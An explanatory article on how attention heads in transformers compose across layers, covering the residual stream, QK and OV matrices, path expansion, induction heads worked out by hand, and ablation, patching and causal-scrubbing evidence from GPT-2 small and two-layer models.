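# How attention heads combine across layers, and whether multi-layer circuits are real

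## What are attention heads, the residual stream and circuits?

A transformer is a type of neural network and, according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the standard architecture for large language models. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its attention heads are small units that move information from earlier words to later ones. The heads sit in layers, so a head in a late layer can use the output of a head in an early layer, and a computation may run through a chain of several heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. They have published many diagrams of such chains, some traced by hand and others found by automated searches. It is still unclear how many of these diagrams describe something the model does.

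### One token's route through GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence concerns GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, so experiments on it need little compute. Researchers often give it the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be continued with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI). The model must predict whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. Across 100,000 such prompts, they found that GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it also counts any other next word as a mistake.

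The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. This prompt has fourteen, counting the comma. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and a second table adds a vector for the token's position. At this stage, the vector for the last token, "to", encodes only the word and its position, with no information about John or Mary.

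That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the fourteenth position. Every position has its own stream, and the model processes all of them in parallel with the same weights. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer (usually called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Both parts compute something from the current vector and add the result to it. After the last layer the stream at any position is therefore a plain sum:

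$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output}) + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} (\text{MLP output})$$

The view of the residual stream as a shared channel comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The stream does no processing of its own. A component "writes" to it by adding a vector and "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer, unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

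At the end, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding. This gives a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,000 vocabulary items, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Because the unembedding acts on a sum, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum too, with one term for each head and each MLP. A researcher can then calculate how much a given head contributed directly to the score for "Mary".

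An MLP works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 small, it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each through a non-linear function, and projects the result back to 768. Only attention heads move information between positions, and only forwards in the text. So if the final position holds the information that the answer is "Mary", one or more heads must have brought it there.

### What a single head computes

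GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. Standard code concatenates the results of a layer's 12 heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own smaller output matrix and adding up the 12 products. Heads in the same layer therefore work independently and add separate contributions to the residual stream, which is why it makes sense to describe what a single head does.

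A head turns the residual stream $x$ at each position into three vectors of 64 numbers. The query, $W_Q x_i$, belongs to the current position $i$ and describes, roughly, the kind of position that would be relevant to it. The key, $W_K x_j$, describes what position $j$ has to offer. The value, $W_V x_j$, is the information that would move if the head attended there. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and applies softmax, which yields positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ expands the average back to 768 numbers. Written out:

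$$\text{score}_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}\, x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The four matrices enter these formulas only in pairs. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix, which determines what the head moves once it attends. Both are 768 by 768, but everything passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so neither can have a rank above 64. Each of a head's inputs therefore covers at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and so does its output. Two heads can easily use parts of the stream that do not overlap, in which case the earlier head's output has no effect on the later one.

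Where an attention head attends is determined separately from what it copies, and this affects the model's behaviour. In models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head also has to raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the current token ("in" or "at") affects how strongly the head attends to "keep" but not what it copies from there.

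### Where the algebra stops being exact

With its attention weights held fixed, a head is a linear map. An attention-only transformer, which keeps the embedding, heads and unembedding but drops the MLP layers, is then a linear function of its input tokens, ignoring normalisation. These models are appealing because one can multiply out their matrices and inspect every route from input to output separately. This expansion doesn't work through an MLP, which has a non-linear function between its two matrices.

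Leaving out the MLP layers removes much of the model. In GPT-2 small they hold about twice as many weights as the attention layers, and Elhage and colleagues call their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes attention-only models as not very good at predicting text and useful mainly for studying how information moves. In the full GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could disable any single MLP after the first and the model still did well on IOI. When they disabled all of those MLPs together, it could no longer do the task, so a diagram that shows only heads leaves out something the model needs.

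Normalisation is a second complication, and attention-only models usually have it too. Before any component reads the stream, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. One can fold every step except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices. The standard deviation depends on everything in the stream at that position, so each component's output slightly rescales what all later components receive from the other components. Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a variable weight on all the routes that pass through that point, and concede that this makes routes through different layers hard to compare.

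Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters at the last step, from heads to logits. They computed each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream, and compared it with the usual shortcut, which keeps the divisor fixed. In GPT-2 small, the shortcut's error averaged 49% of the size of the true effect. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing the divisors with constants, one block at a time. The final loss on held-out text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a model fine-tuned without the change, and the discrepancy fell to zero because nothing non-linear remained between a head and the logits. The 49% figure does not directly apply to connections between two heads, but GPT-2 does the same division before computing every query, key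 and value, so multiplying its weight matrices gives results that are correct only up to a factor that changes with the input.

### Edges, paths and circuits

Because all components read the same running sum, one can draw a transformer as a graph. The nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the embedding and the final output. An edge directly connects one component's output to another's input, and each component has an edge to every component downstream of it, including those many layers away. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. The number is that high because each head has three inputs (queries, keys and values), and a connection into each is a separate edge. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) defines a "virtual weight" for each edge, the product of the earlier component's output matrix and the later one's input matrix. For an edge from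 head A to the queries of head B, this is $W_Q^{B} W_O^{A}$, which describes how much of what A writes falls into the part of the stream from which B builds its queries.

The architecture supplies all of these edges before training starts. Each edge is a possible connection, which the trained model may or may not use. The same is true of a path, which is a chain of edges. GPT-2 small has 380,160 possible sets of three heads from three different layers. Each of the two links between them can enter through the later head's queries, keys or values, so there are about 3.4 million three-head paths, not counting any that pass through an MLP.

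*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) notes that some authors use "circuit" for the QK and OV matrices of a single head, others for individual heads that matter for a task, and others for a subgraph. The subgraph sense is the useful one for multi-layer paths. In this sense, a circuit is a subset of the model's components and edges that is proposed to carry out a given behaviour, such as IOI.

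### Ablation and patching

Researchers learn which edges a model relies on by intervening while it runs. In ablation, they replace an internal activation with something uninformative and observe how the output changes. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average activation as a fixed offset. They instead used average activations over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated.

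Patching replaces an activation with the value it had on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe running a model on "The Louvre is in" and saving its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English statements about where something is, so the experiment cannot detect components that deal only with those shared features.

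Inserting an activation from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary, and inserting a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree. Corrupting one head changes nothing if another head can do the same job. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over copying the name only when the usual heads are disabled. Restoring one head changes nothing if the task also needs another head that is still corrupted.

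Patching a whole component changes what every later component receives from it, so testing a single edge requires a narrower change. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines edge patching as changing a component's output only as it enters one particular recipient, while all the others receive the original. Path patching does the same for a chosen set of routes. It can distinguish two cases that look identical under ordinary patching: A may affect the output through B, or A may affect the output directly while B reads A and only boosts or dampens the result.

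To test a complete circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cautions that the usual workflow, which takes one dataset per task and returns one circuit, cannot reveal several mechanisms for the same task if the model has them.

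### When is a path true of the model?

The circuit that Wang and colleagues drew for IOI includes a chain of three heads. Head A detects that "John" occurs twice, and head B moves this information to the final position. There it changes head C's queries, so that head C attends to "Mary" instead of "John" and copies the name.

If the diagram is correct, changing A's output only where it enters B must change what B writes, and passing that change on to C alone must change where C attends and, in the end, the model's answer. Confirming the two links separately is not enough, because A might affect one aspect of B's output while C uses another. Both links would then be real, but A would not affect C through B.

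Damaging any part of a network tends to hurt it, so some effect will almost always turn up. A measured effect should therefore be compared with a null model, in which the claimed structure is absent by construction. For example, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablate a circuit, then ablate a random set of components from outside it with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs. They count only the extra damage from ablating the circuit as evidence for it. For a path, the natural comparison is with similar paths that nobody has claimed.

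A search artefact is an edge or path that a search reports but the model does not rely on. It may come from the value used for ablation, the cut-off for keeping an edge, or the choice of prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites earlier findings that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method, and that patching part of an activation can produce effects that look causal through pathways dormant in normal use. A search can also miss a path that the model does use, because a backup head compensates when that path is ablated.

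Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, and they test their methods on small models trained to contain a known one. For an ordinary model, researchers have to test a chain drawn from A through B to C by experiment. They need to check whether, on the prompts in question, the model's answer depends on A's output reaching C through B, and whether it depends on this route more than on comparable routes that the diagram leaves out. They also need to check whether the same chain would have appeared with a different ablation, cut-off or search method.

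## In what ways can a head use an earlier head's output?

An earlier head's output can enter a later head's queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues named the three cases accordingly.

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's queries, and so what the later head searches for from the current position.
- In K-composition, it changes the later head's keys, and so how well each position matches a query.
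- In V-composition, it changes the later head's values, and so what the later head copies from the positions it attends to.

In the IOI chain from head A through B to C, B copies A's output to the final position (V-composition), and B's output then changes C's queries (Q-composition).

Because the three inputs are separate, an experimenter can cut one and leave the others alone. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, did this in a tiny two-layer model with one head per layer. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second head's query input lowered accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the value input and 27% for the key input. These drops add up to far more than 100% because the second head needs both the right queries and the right values, and losing either is enough to ruin the answer.

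### Expanding a two-layer model into paths

The algebra is simplest in an attention-only transformer with two layers, ignoring normalisation. Let $x^0_i$ be the embedding at position $i$. Each first-layer head $a$ adds its output to it:

$$x^1_i = x^0_i + \sum_{a}\sum_{j \le i} A^{a}_{ij}\, W^{a}_{OV}\, x^0_j$$

Here $A^a$ holds the head's attention weights and $W^a_{OV}$ is its OV matrix. Each second-layer head $b$ does the same with $x^1$ as its input, and the unembedding $W_U$ turns the result into logits. Substituting the first layer into the second and multiplying out the brackets gives four groups of terms:

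$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{logits}_i = {} & W_U x^0_i && \text{(direct path)}\\
& + \sum_{a}\sum_j A^{a}_{ij}\, W_U W^{a}_{OV}\, x^0_j && \text{(one first-layer head)}\\
& + \sum_{b}\sum_j A^{b}_{ij}\, W_U W^{b}_{OV}\, x^0_j && \text{(one second-layer head)}\\
& + \sum_{a,b}\sum_j (A^{b}A^{a})_{ij}\, W_U W^{b}_{OV} W^{a}_{OV}\, x^0_j && \text{(two heads in sequence)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Path expansion, as Elhage and colleagues call it, rewrites a product with one factor per layer as a sum with one term for every path from an input token to the output. For two layers with 12 heads each, the sum has 169 terms: one for the direct path, 24 for paths through a single head, and 144 for paths through two heads.

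The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can only predict what tends to follow that token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A single-head term moves information from one earlier token and uses it to adjust the prediction. The two-head terms are the V-composition. Without them, a two-layer model whose second-layer attention ignored the first layer would be a one-layer model with extra heads.

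Q- and K-composition affect this formula only through $A^b$, because the second layer computes its attention from $x^1$, which already includes the first layer's output. The expansion is exact only if we take as given the attention patterns the model computed on the text in question. A first-layer head can therefore have small terms in the logit formula and still be essential, if its output determines where a later head attends.

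### Expanding the attention score

The same trick shows what went into $A^b$. Write $x^1_i = x^0_i + r_i$, where $r_i$ is everything the first-layer heads wrote at position $i$. A second-layer head with QK matrix $W_{QK}$ computes its score from this sum on both sides. Leaving out the constant scaling factor:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{score}_{ij} &= (x^0_i + r_i)^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, (x^0_j + r_j)\\
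&= \underbrace{x^{0\top}_i W_{QK}\, x^0_j}_{\text{no composition}} + \underbrace{r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x^0_j}_{\text{query side}} + \underbrace{x^{0\top}_i W_{QK}\, r_j}_{\text{key side}} + \underbrace{r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j}_{\text{both}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The term without composition compares the token at $i$ with the token at $j$, which is the only comparison a one-layer model can make. The query-side term compares what earlier heads gathered at position $i$ with the bare token at $j$, and the key-side term compares the bare token at $i$ with what earlier heads gathered at position $j$. The last term compares what earlier heads gathered at both positions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that it could help a second-layer head look for an earlier occurrence of the last two tokens instead of just the last one. One first-layer head would bring the previous token to the query side, and another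 would bring the token from two places back to the key side.

The "both" term also complicates experiments. Deleting the first layer's output from either the query side or the key side removes that side's term and the "both" term. The sum of the two effects on the score therefore counts the "both" term twice, unlike the effect of deleting the output from both sides at once. Tan and colleagues derive a related result for two edges that enter the same input of a component. For small changes, the combined effect on the model's output differs from the sum of the separate effects by a product of the two changes, weighted by how the rest of the network responds. They conclude that scoring edges one at a time isn't always enough to assess a path.

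The scores then go through softmax, so raising one position's score reduces the attention on all the others, by an amount that depends on their scores. So no single matrix describes the effect of Q- or K-composition on the later head's output. V-composition is simpler, because moving information twice is equivalent to moving it once.

### Two heads that act as one

In V-composition, head 2 collects what head 1 wrote at each intermediate position $k$. The attention weights mix positions and the OV matrices act within a position, so one can regroup them:

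$$\sum_k A^{2}_{ik}\, W^{2}_{OV} \Big( \sum_j A^{1}_{kj}\, W^{1}_{OV}\, x_j \Big) = \sum_j (A^{2}A^{1})_{ij}\; W^{2}_{OV} W^{1}_{OV}\; x_j$$

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary head's output, with attention pattern $A^2A^1$ and OV matrix $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. The product $A^2A^1$ is a valid attention pattern because its entries are never negative, each row sums to one, and no position attends to a later one. Ferrando and colleagues write the OV product in the opposite order because they treat the stream as a row vector instead of a column.

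Two previous-token heads in sequence are an easy case. Suppose each puts all its attention on the token just before the current one, except at the first position, where it can only attend to itself. For a text of four tokens, the two patterns and their product are:

$$
A^1 = A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
A^2A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}
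$$

In the product, position 3 reads from position 1 and position 4 reads from position 2, so the virtual head attends two tokens back. If each head instead put 80% of its attention on the previous token and 20% on the current one, the virtual head would put 64% two tokens back, 32% one token back and 4% on the current token. Composition therefore spreads attention across more tokens unless each head puts nearly all of its attention on one token. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already provide any benefit of attending there. The same construction could combine a head that finds the subject of a clause with one that finds the previous clause.

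A virtual head has to pass information through an intermediate position, and each step can only move it forwards in the text. Suppose the current token is the second "A" in a text that contained "A B" earlier. It would be useful to attend to the first "A" and from there step to the "B" after it. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that no virtual head can do this, because the position of the first "A" can never hold information about a later token. The position of "B" has to take in information about "A" first, which requires K-composition.

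### An induction head worked by hand

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Given C A B D A, it should predict B. One layer is not enough for this because, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the embeddings of "B" and the second "A" have nothing in common that a head could match.

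Two heads can do it. Suppose each of the four tokens has a one-hot vector, a list of four numbers with a single 1 and the rest 0. The residual stream has three blocks of four numbers: one for the current token, one for the previous token and one for the output. The embedding fills the first block and leaves the other two empty.

Head 1 is a previous-token head. At each position, it copies the preceding token into the previous-token block. Position 1 has no preceding token, so it attends to itself, which is harmless here.

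Head 2 takes its query from the current-token block and its keys from the previous-token block. The score is 10 if the query and key match and 0 if they don't. At position 5 the query is A, and the only position with A in its previous-token block is position 3, where the token is B.

| Position | Current token | Previous-token block | Score from position 5 | Attention from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
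| 1 | C | C | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | A | C | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | B | A | 10 | 0.9998 |
| 4 | D | B | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.00005 |

The attention to B comes from the softmax, with one score of 10 and four of 0:

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 4} = \frac{22{,}026.5}{22{,}030.5} \approx 0.9998$$

Head 2 takes its values from the current-token block, so it copies B into the output block. The unembedding reads that block and predicts B.

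The whole score of 10 comes from the key-side term; the other three terms are zero. The embeddings are zero in the previous-token block, where head 2 reads its keys, so the term without composition and the query-side term are both zero. Head 1 writes nothing into the current-token block, where head 2 reads its queries, so the "both" term is zero too.

Without head 1, the previous-token block stays empty and every score is 0. Head 2 then spreads its attention evenly, so B gets 0.2. Because A occurs twice in the sequence, the copied mixture is 0.4 A and 0.2 of each other token, and the model wrongly predicts A. The correct answer therefore depends on head 1, even though head 1 never writes to the output block and never attends to B from position 5. The two attention patterns alone show one head attending to the previous token and another attending to B, but they don't show that the second depends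 on the first.

Keeping head 1 but matching the query to the current-token block doesn't work either. Position 5 would then attend about half to each of the two A's and again copy A.

Real induction heads process longer texts. If the text had 1,024 tokens, the maximum for GPT-2, and still only one match, the same score of 10 would give B an attention of 0.956, because attention is now shared with 1,023 other positions. When there is no match, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token and contribute almost nothing.

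The vectors don't need to be one-hot. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, ran a similar calculation on a sequence of six random 768-number vectors repeated three times. With a fixed previous-token pattern and an identity matrix for the matching, the second head attended to the positions that followed earlier copies of the current vector.

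### Other ways to get the same behaviour

Xu and colleagues tested what head 1 supplies by building it into the architecture. In their modified attention, each head mixes a position's key with the previous position's key, and does the same for values, in learned proportions. This takes only four extra numbers per head. If the key comes entirely from the previous token and the value entirely from the current one, a single head can do induction. They trained models on random sequences in which a repeated token always had the same successor. The modified model learned the task perfectly with one layer, while the standard transformer needed two. So for this task, the second layer needs only a one-place shift from the first.

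The same behaviour can come from Q-composition. In the sequence C A B D A, head 1 would attend from the second "A" to the first and copy its position, "2". Head 2 would use this in its query, add one, and attend to position 3. It can add one because position vectors often follow sine waves, so moving one place along rotates the vector, and a QK matrix can apply that rotation. *induction heads illustrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that this version requires head 1 to copy position information through its OV matrix. Some models add position vectors only when they compute queries and keys, so the residual stream has no position vectors to copy. The models that Elhage and colleagues analysed were of this kind, so they could not use this version unless they worked out positions some other way.

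Head 2 has the same attention pattern and output in both versions, so a researcher can't use either to determine which version a model uses. Deleting head 1 doesn't distinguish them either, because it breaks both. To tell them apart, the researcher has to intervene on head 2's queries and keys separately.

### How heads avoid each other

In the worked example, head 1 wrote to a block that the embedding left empty. Real models have no labelled blocks, but a head can write to and read from its own set of directions in the stream, called a subspace. If a later head reads from none of the directions an earlier head writes to, the virtual weight between them is zero.

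Muşat and colleagues found such a division in a two-layer model with one head per layer, which they trained to match items to labels. The stream had four subspaces: one for the embeddings, one for what head 1 wrote, one for what head 2 copied from the embeddings, and one for what head 2 copied from head 1. These correspond to the four groups of terms in the path expansion. For their theoretical analysis, they enforced the separation by appending each layer's output to the stream instead of adding it. This doubles the stream's width at each layer, so after 12 layers with one head each, it would be 4,096 times as wide as the embedding.

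An ordinary transformer doesn't have room to keep all its heads separate. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads of a single layer can together fill the full width of the residual stream. Taylor points out that when a layer's heads can do this and their outputs aren't small, some heads must interact with heads in the previous layer, though particular pairs can stay separate.

Partial overlap is therefore normal. A vector in a random direction in a 768-dimensional stream has, on average, one twelfth of its squared length inside any given 64-dimensional subspace. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines composition by whether a head's query, key or value matrix reads from a subspace that an earlier head has affected. Taken literally, this definition would include nearly every pair of heads in different layers, even pairs with random weights. Only an overlap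 larger than chance suggests that training produced it, and even then the model may not rely on it.

The connections are also fixed once training ends. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* that, at any token, a standard transformer can switch whole heads on or off but can't switch the connection between two particular heads. A head switches off by attending to a "sink", a token from which it copies almost nothing. Suppose a model needs head A to feed head C, and head B to feed head D. If all four heads share a subspace, A's output also reaches D and B's output also reaches C, so the two circuits interfere. Giving each pair its own subspace prevents the interference, but A can never reach D, even on a text where that would help. Models whose heads share subspaces will contain connections that are active only as side effects of others,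 and ablating one of these may well change the output a little.

### Why the number of paths grows so fast

At every layer, each existing path can either pass through one of the new heads or bypass them all. With 12 heads per layer, each layer therefore multiplies the number of terms in the path expansion by 13, giving 169 terms after two layers and 2,197 after three. Most of the growth is in the longer paths. Going from 6 layers to 12 doubles the number of heads, but it multiplies the number of two-head sequences by 4.4 and three-head sequences by 11.

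These figures cover only V-composition. Once queries and keys count as well, a term is no longer a simple chain, because a head's queries, keys and values can each come through a different path from earlier layers. Taylor treats all the heads in a layer as one and counts ten terms for two layers: three without composition, three with one kind of composition, and four with two or three kinds at once. Extending this count to three layers gives 1,010 terms, and four layers give just over a billion. The full expansion is only approximate, since softmax doesn't act on each term separately. A circuit diagram that shows one chain through a head's queries treats the head's keys and values as fixed, and the chain might have a different effect if they changed.

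Elhage and colleagues thought this abundance could help the model. An ordinary head is a large unit, with a full attention pattern and 64 dimensions to copy, which seems wasteful for a small job such as checking whether a passage is in the past tense. Virtual heads could do many such jobs without using more heads. For researchers, the abundance is mostly a problem. Taylor considers the expansion useful only if a few terms, preferably short ones, account for most of the result. Each head reads and writes only a small part of the stream, which gives some reason to hope for this, but Taylor treats it as something to check by experiment.

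## Do two-layer models trained from scratch compose their heads?

A two-layer attention-only transformer is the smallest model in which heads can compose, but the architecture does not force them to. Several groups have trained such models from random weights and found that the heads did compose, usually to form induction heads. The connections were messier than the standard diagram, in which one previous-token head feeds one induction head.

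### One strong connection

Elhage and colleagues studied a two-layer language model with 12 heads per layer. For every pair of heads across the two layers, they multiplied the first-layer head's OV matrix by the second-layer head's QK matrix (for Q- and K-composition) or OV matrix (for V-composition). They took the product's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and divided it by the norms of the two original matrices. They then subtracted the score expected from random matrices of the same shape.

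Several second-layer heads drew on one particular first-layer head for their keys. That first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and less strongly to the current token and the one two places back. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next, as induction heads should.

Ordinary prose is a weak test of induction, since a head could attend to likely continuations without matching the current token to an earlier one. A stronger test used a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help there, but the heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. A single layer can't do this, and the Q-composition version of induction is unlikely in these models because their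 residual streams hold no position vectors. Even without the scores, then, the behaviour suggests K-composition.

The team also checked whether the weights could carry out induction. For matching, a token in the query must score highly against the same token in the shifted key. For copying, attending to a token must raise that token's own logit. Both should produce mostly positive eigenvalues, because a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens reinforces itself. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. All the induction heads were near the positive extreme on both measures.

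Elhage and colleagues asked whether this check was circular, since they had chosen the heads for their large K-composition. They concluded that it wasn't, because a large product needn't have positive eigenvalues, and K-composition doesn't measure the head's own OV matrix. They conceded that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, because a matrix that has them can still lower the logits of some of its input tokens.

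### How much do virtual heads add?

V-composition is harder to ablate than a head, because a virtual head exists only in the expanded equations. Any one of them might also be negligible while all 144 together matter. Elhage and colleagues got around both problems with an algorithm that removes every path above a chosen length:

1. Run the model normally and save every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. The prediction now depends only on the direct path from the current token.
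3. Run it again with the same fixed patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. Those outputs came from the embeddings alone, so the prediction now includes the direct path and every single-head term.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. The second-layer heads had by then read what the first layer wrote, so the prediction now includes the two-head terms too.

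The last run reproduces the full two-layer model, and a deeper model needs one more run for each additional layer. The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal value of the longer paths that the later run adds. In this model, the drop from step 3 to step 4 was small, so virtual heads added little. The second-layer heads accounted for more of the single-head contribution than the first-layer heads did.

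Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the small drop is evidence only against V-composition. The drop is also averaged over all text, so a virtual head that helps on a few rare passages would barely affect it. Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

### The bug in the composition diagram

After publication, the team found that a software bug had distorted their diagram of composition scores. When several matrices are multiplied, one can move the last one to the front without changing the trace or the non-zero eigenvalues of the product. Their software used this shortcut to save time, but also applied it to the Frobenius norm, which can change. A small example shows the problem:

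$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both products have a trace of zero and only zero eigenvalues, but their norms are 0 and 1.

The faulty score was high when a second-layer head built its query from the part of the stream that the first-layer head had moved information into. Induction heads do this, so the diagram highlighted them and filtered out most other composition. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the model contains more composition than they first thought. The random-token test and the ablation don't depend on the faulty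 calculation, but the paper's remark that most heads take part in no substantial composition does, because it describes the original diagram.

### Giving a single layer shifted keys

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads appeared over the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads and never gained much from context.

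We would expect this if induction heads needed composition and drove in-context learning, but the evidence is correlational. A second layer could help in many other ways, and much else may change in the same window. Apart from a few runs on different data, the models also trained on the same text in the same order.

The researchers therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of each position with the key of the position before it:

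$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is one learned number per head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. A head can then match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer, as in Xu and colleagues' modified attention, which also mixes values.

With shifted keys, one-layer models learned to use context and deeper models learned to do so sooner, as expected if the lack of shifted keys is what holds one-layer models back. Because the one-layer model still has only one layer, this experiment separates the effect of shifted keys from anything else a second layer might contribute. It doesn't show that an ordinary two-layer model gets its shifted keys from one particular head. Olsson and colleagues also warn against strong conclusions about large models, in which induction heads may explain only part of how the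 models use context and the mechanism may change later in training.

They also removed heads from small models after training. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. This can happen because the score is a difference between two losses. If a model gets worse at ordinary prediction, the context can correct more of its mistakes.

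### Is the two-head diagram enough?

Causal scrubbing tests whether a diagram contains everything that matters, which is harder to show than that a connection matters. The experimenter states which inputs each component needs, then replaces all its other inputs with those from a randomly chosen text. If the statement is right, the model should perform as well as before.

Researchers applied this method to a two-layer attention-only model with 8 heads per layer, two of which were induction heads. They measured the model's loss on web text, counting only predictions that followed a chosen set of tokens after which induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text from the rest of the model. The gap of 0.053 is the induction heads' contribution, and a hypothesis's score is the share of this gap that it recovers.

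The standard account of induction makes three claims, which the researchers tested separately:

- The induction heads' values come only from the token embeddings. This recovered 90%.
- Their queries come only from the token embeddings. This recovered 51%.
- Their keys come only from the previous-token head, which always copies from the position just before. This recovered 79%.

With all three restrictions in place at once, the model recovered only 35%.

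The 79% result is good evidence for K-composition because most of the benefit remained even though the direct route from the embeddings to the keys and the other seven first-layer heads all carried the wrong text. The 51% result shows that the standard account is most wrong about the queries, for which it allows no composition.

The researchers then revised their hypothesis step by step:

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
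|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, but with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with queries and keys drawing on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, with three heads treated as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

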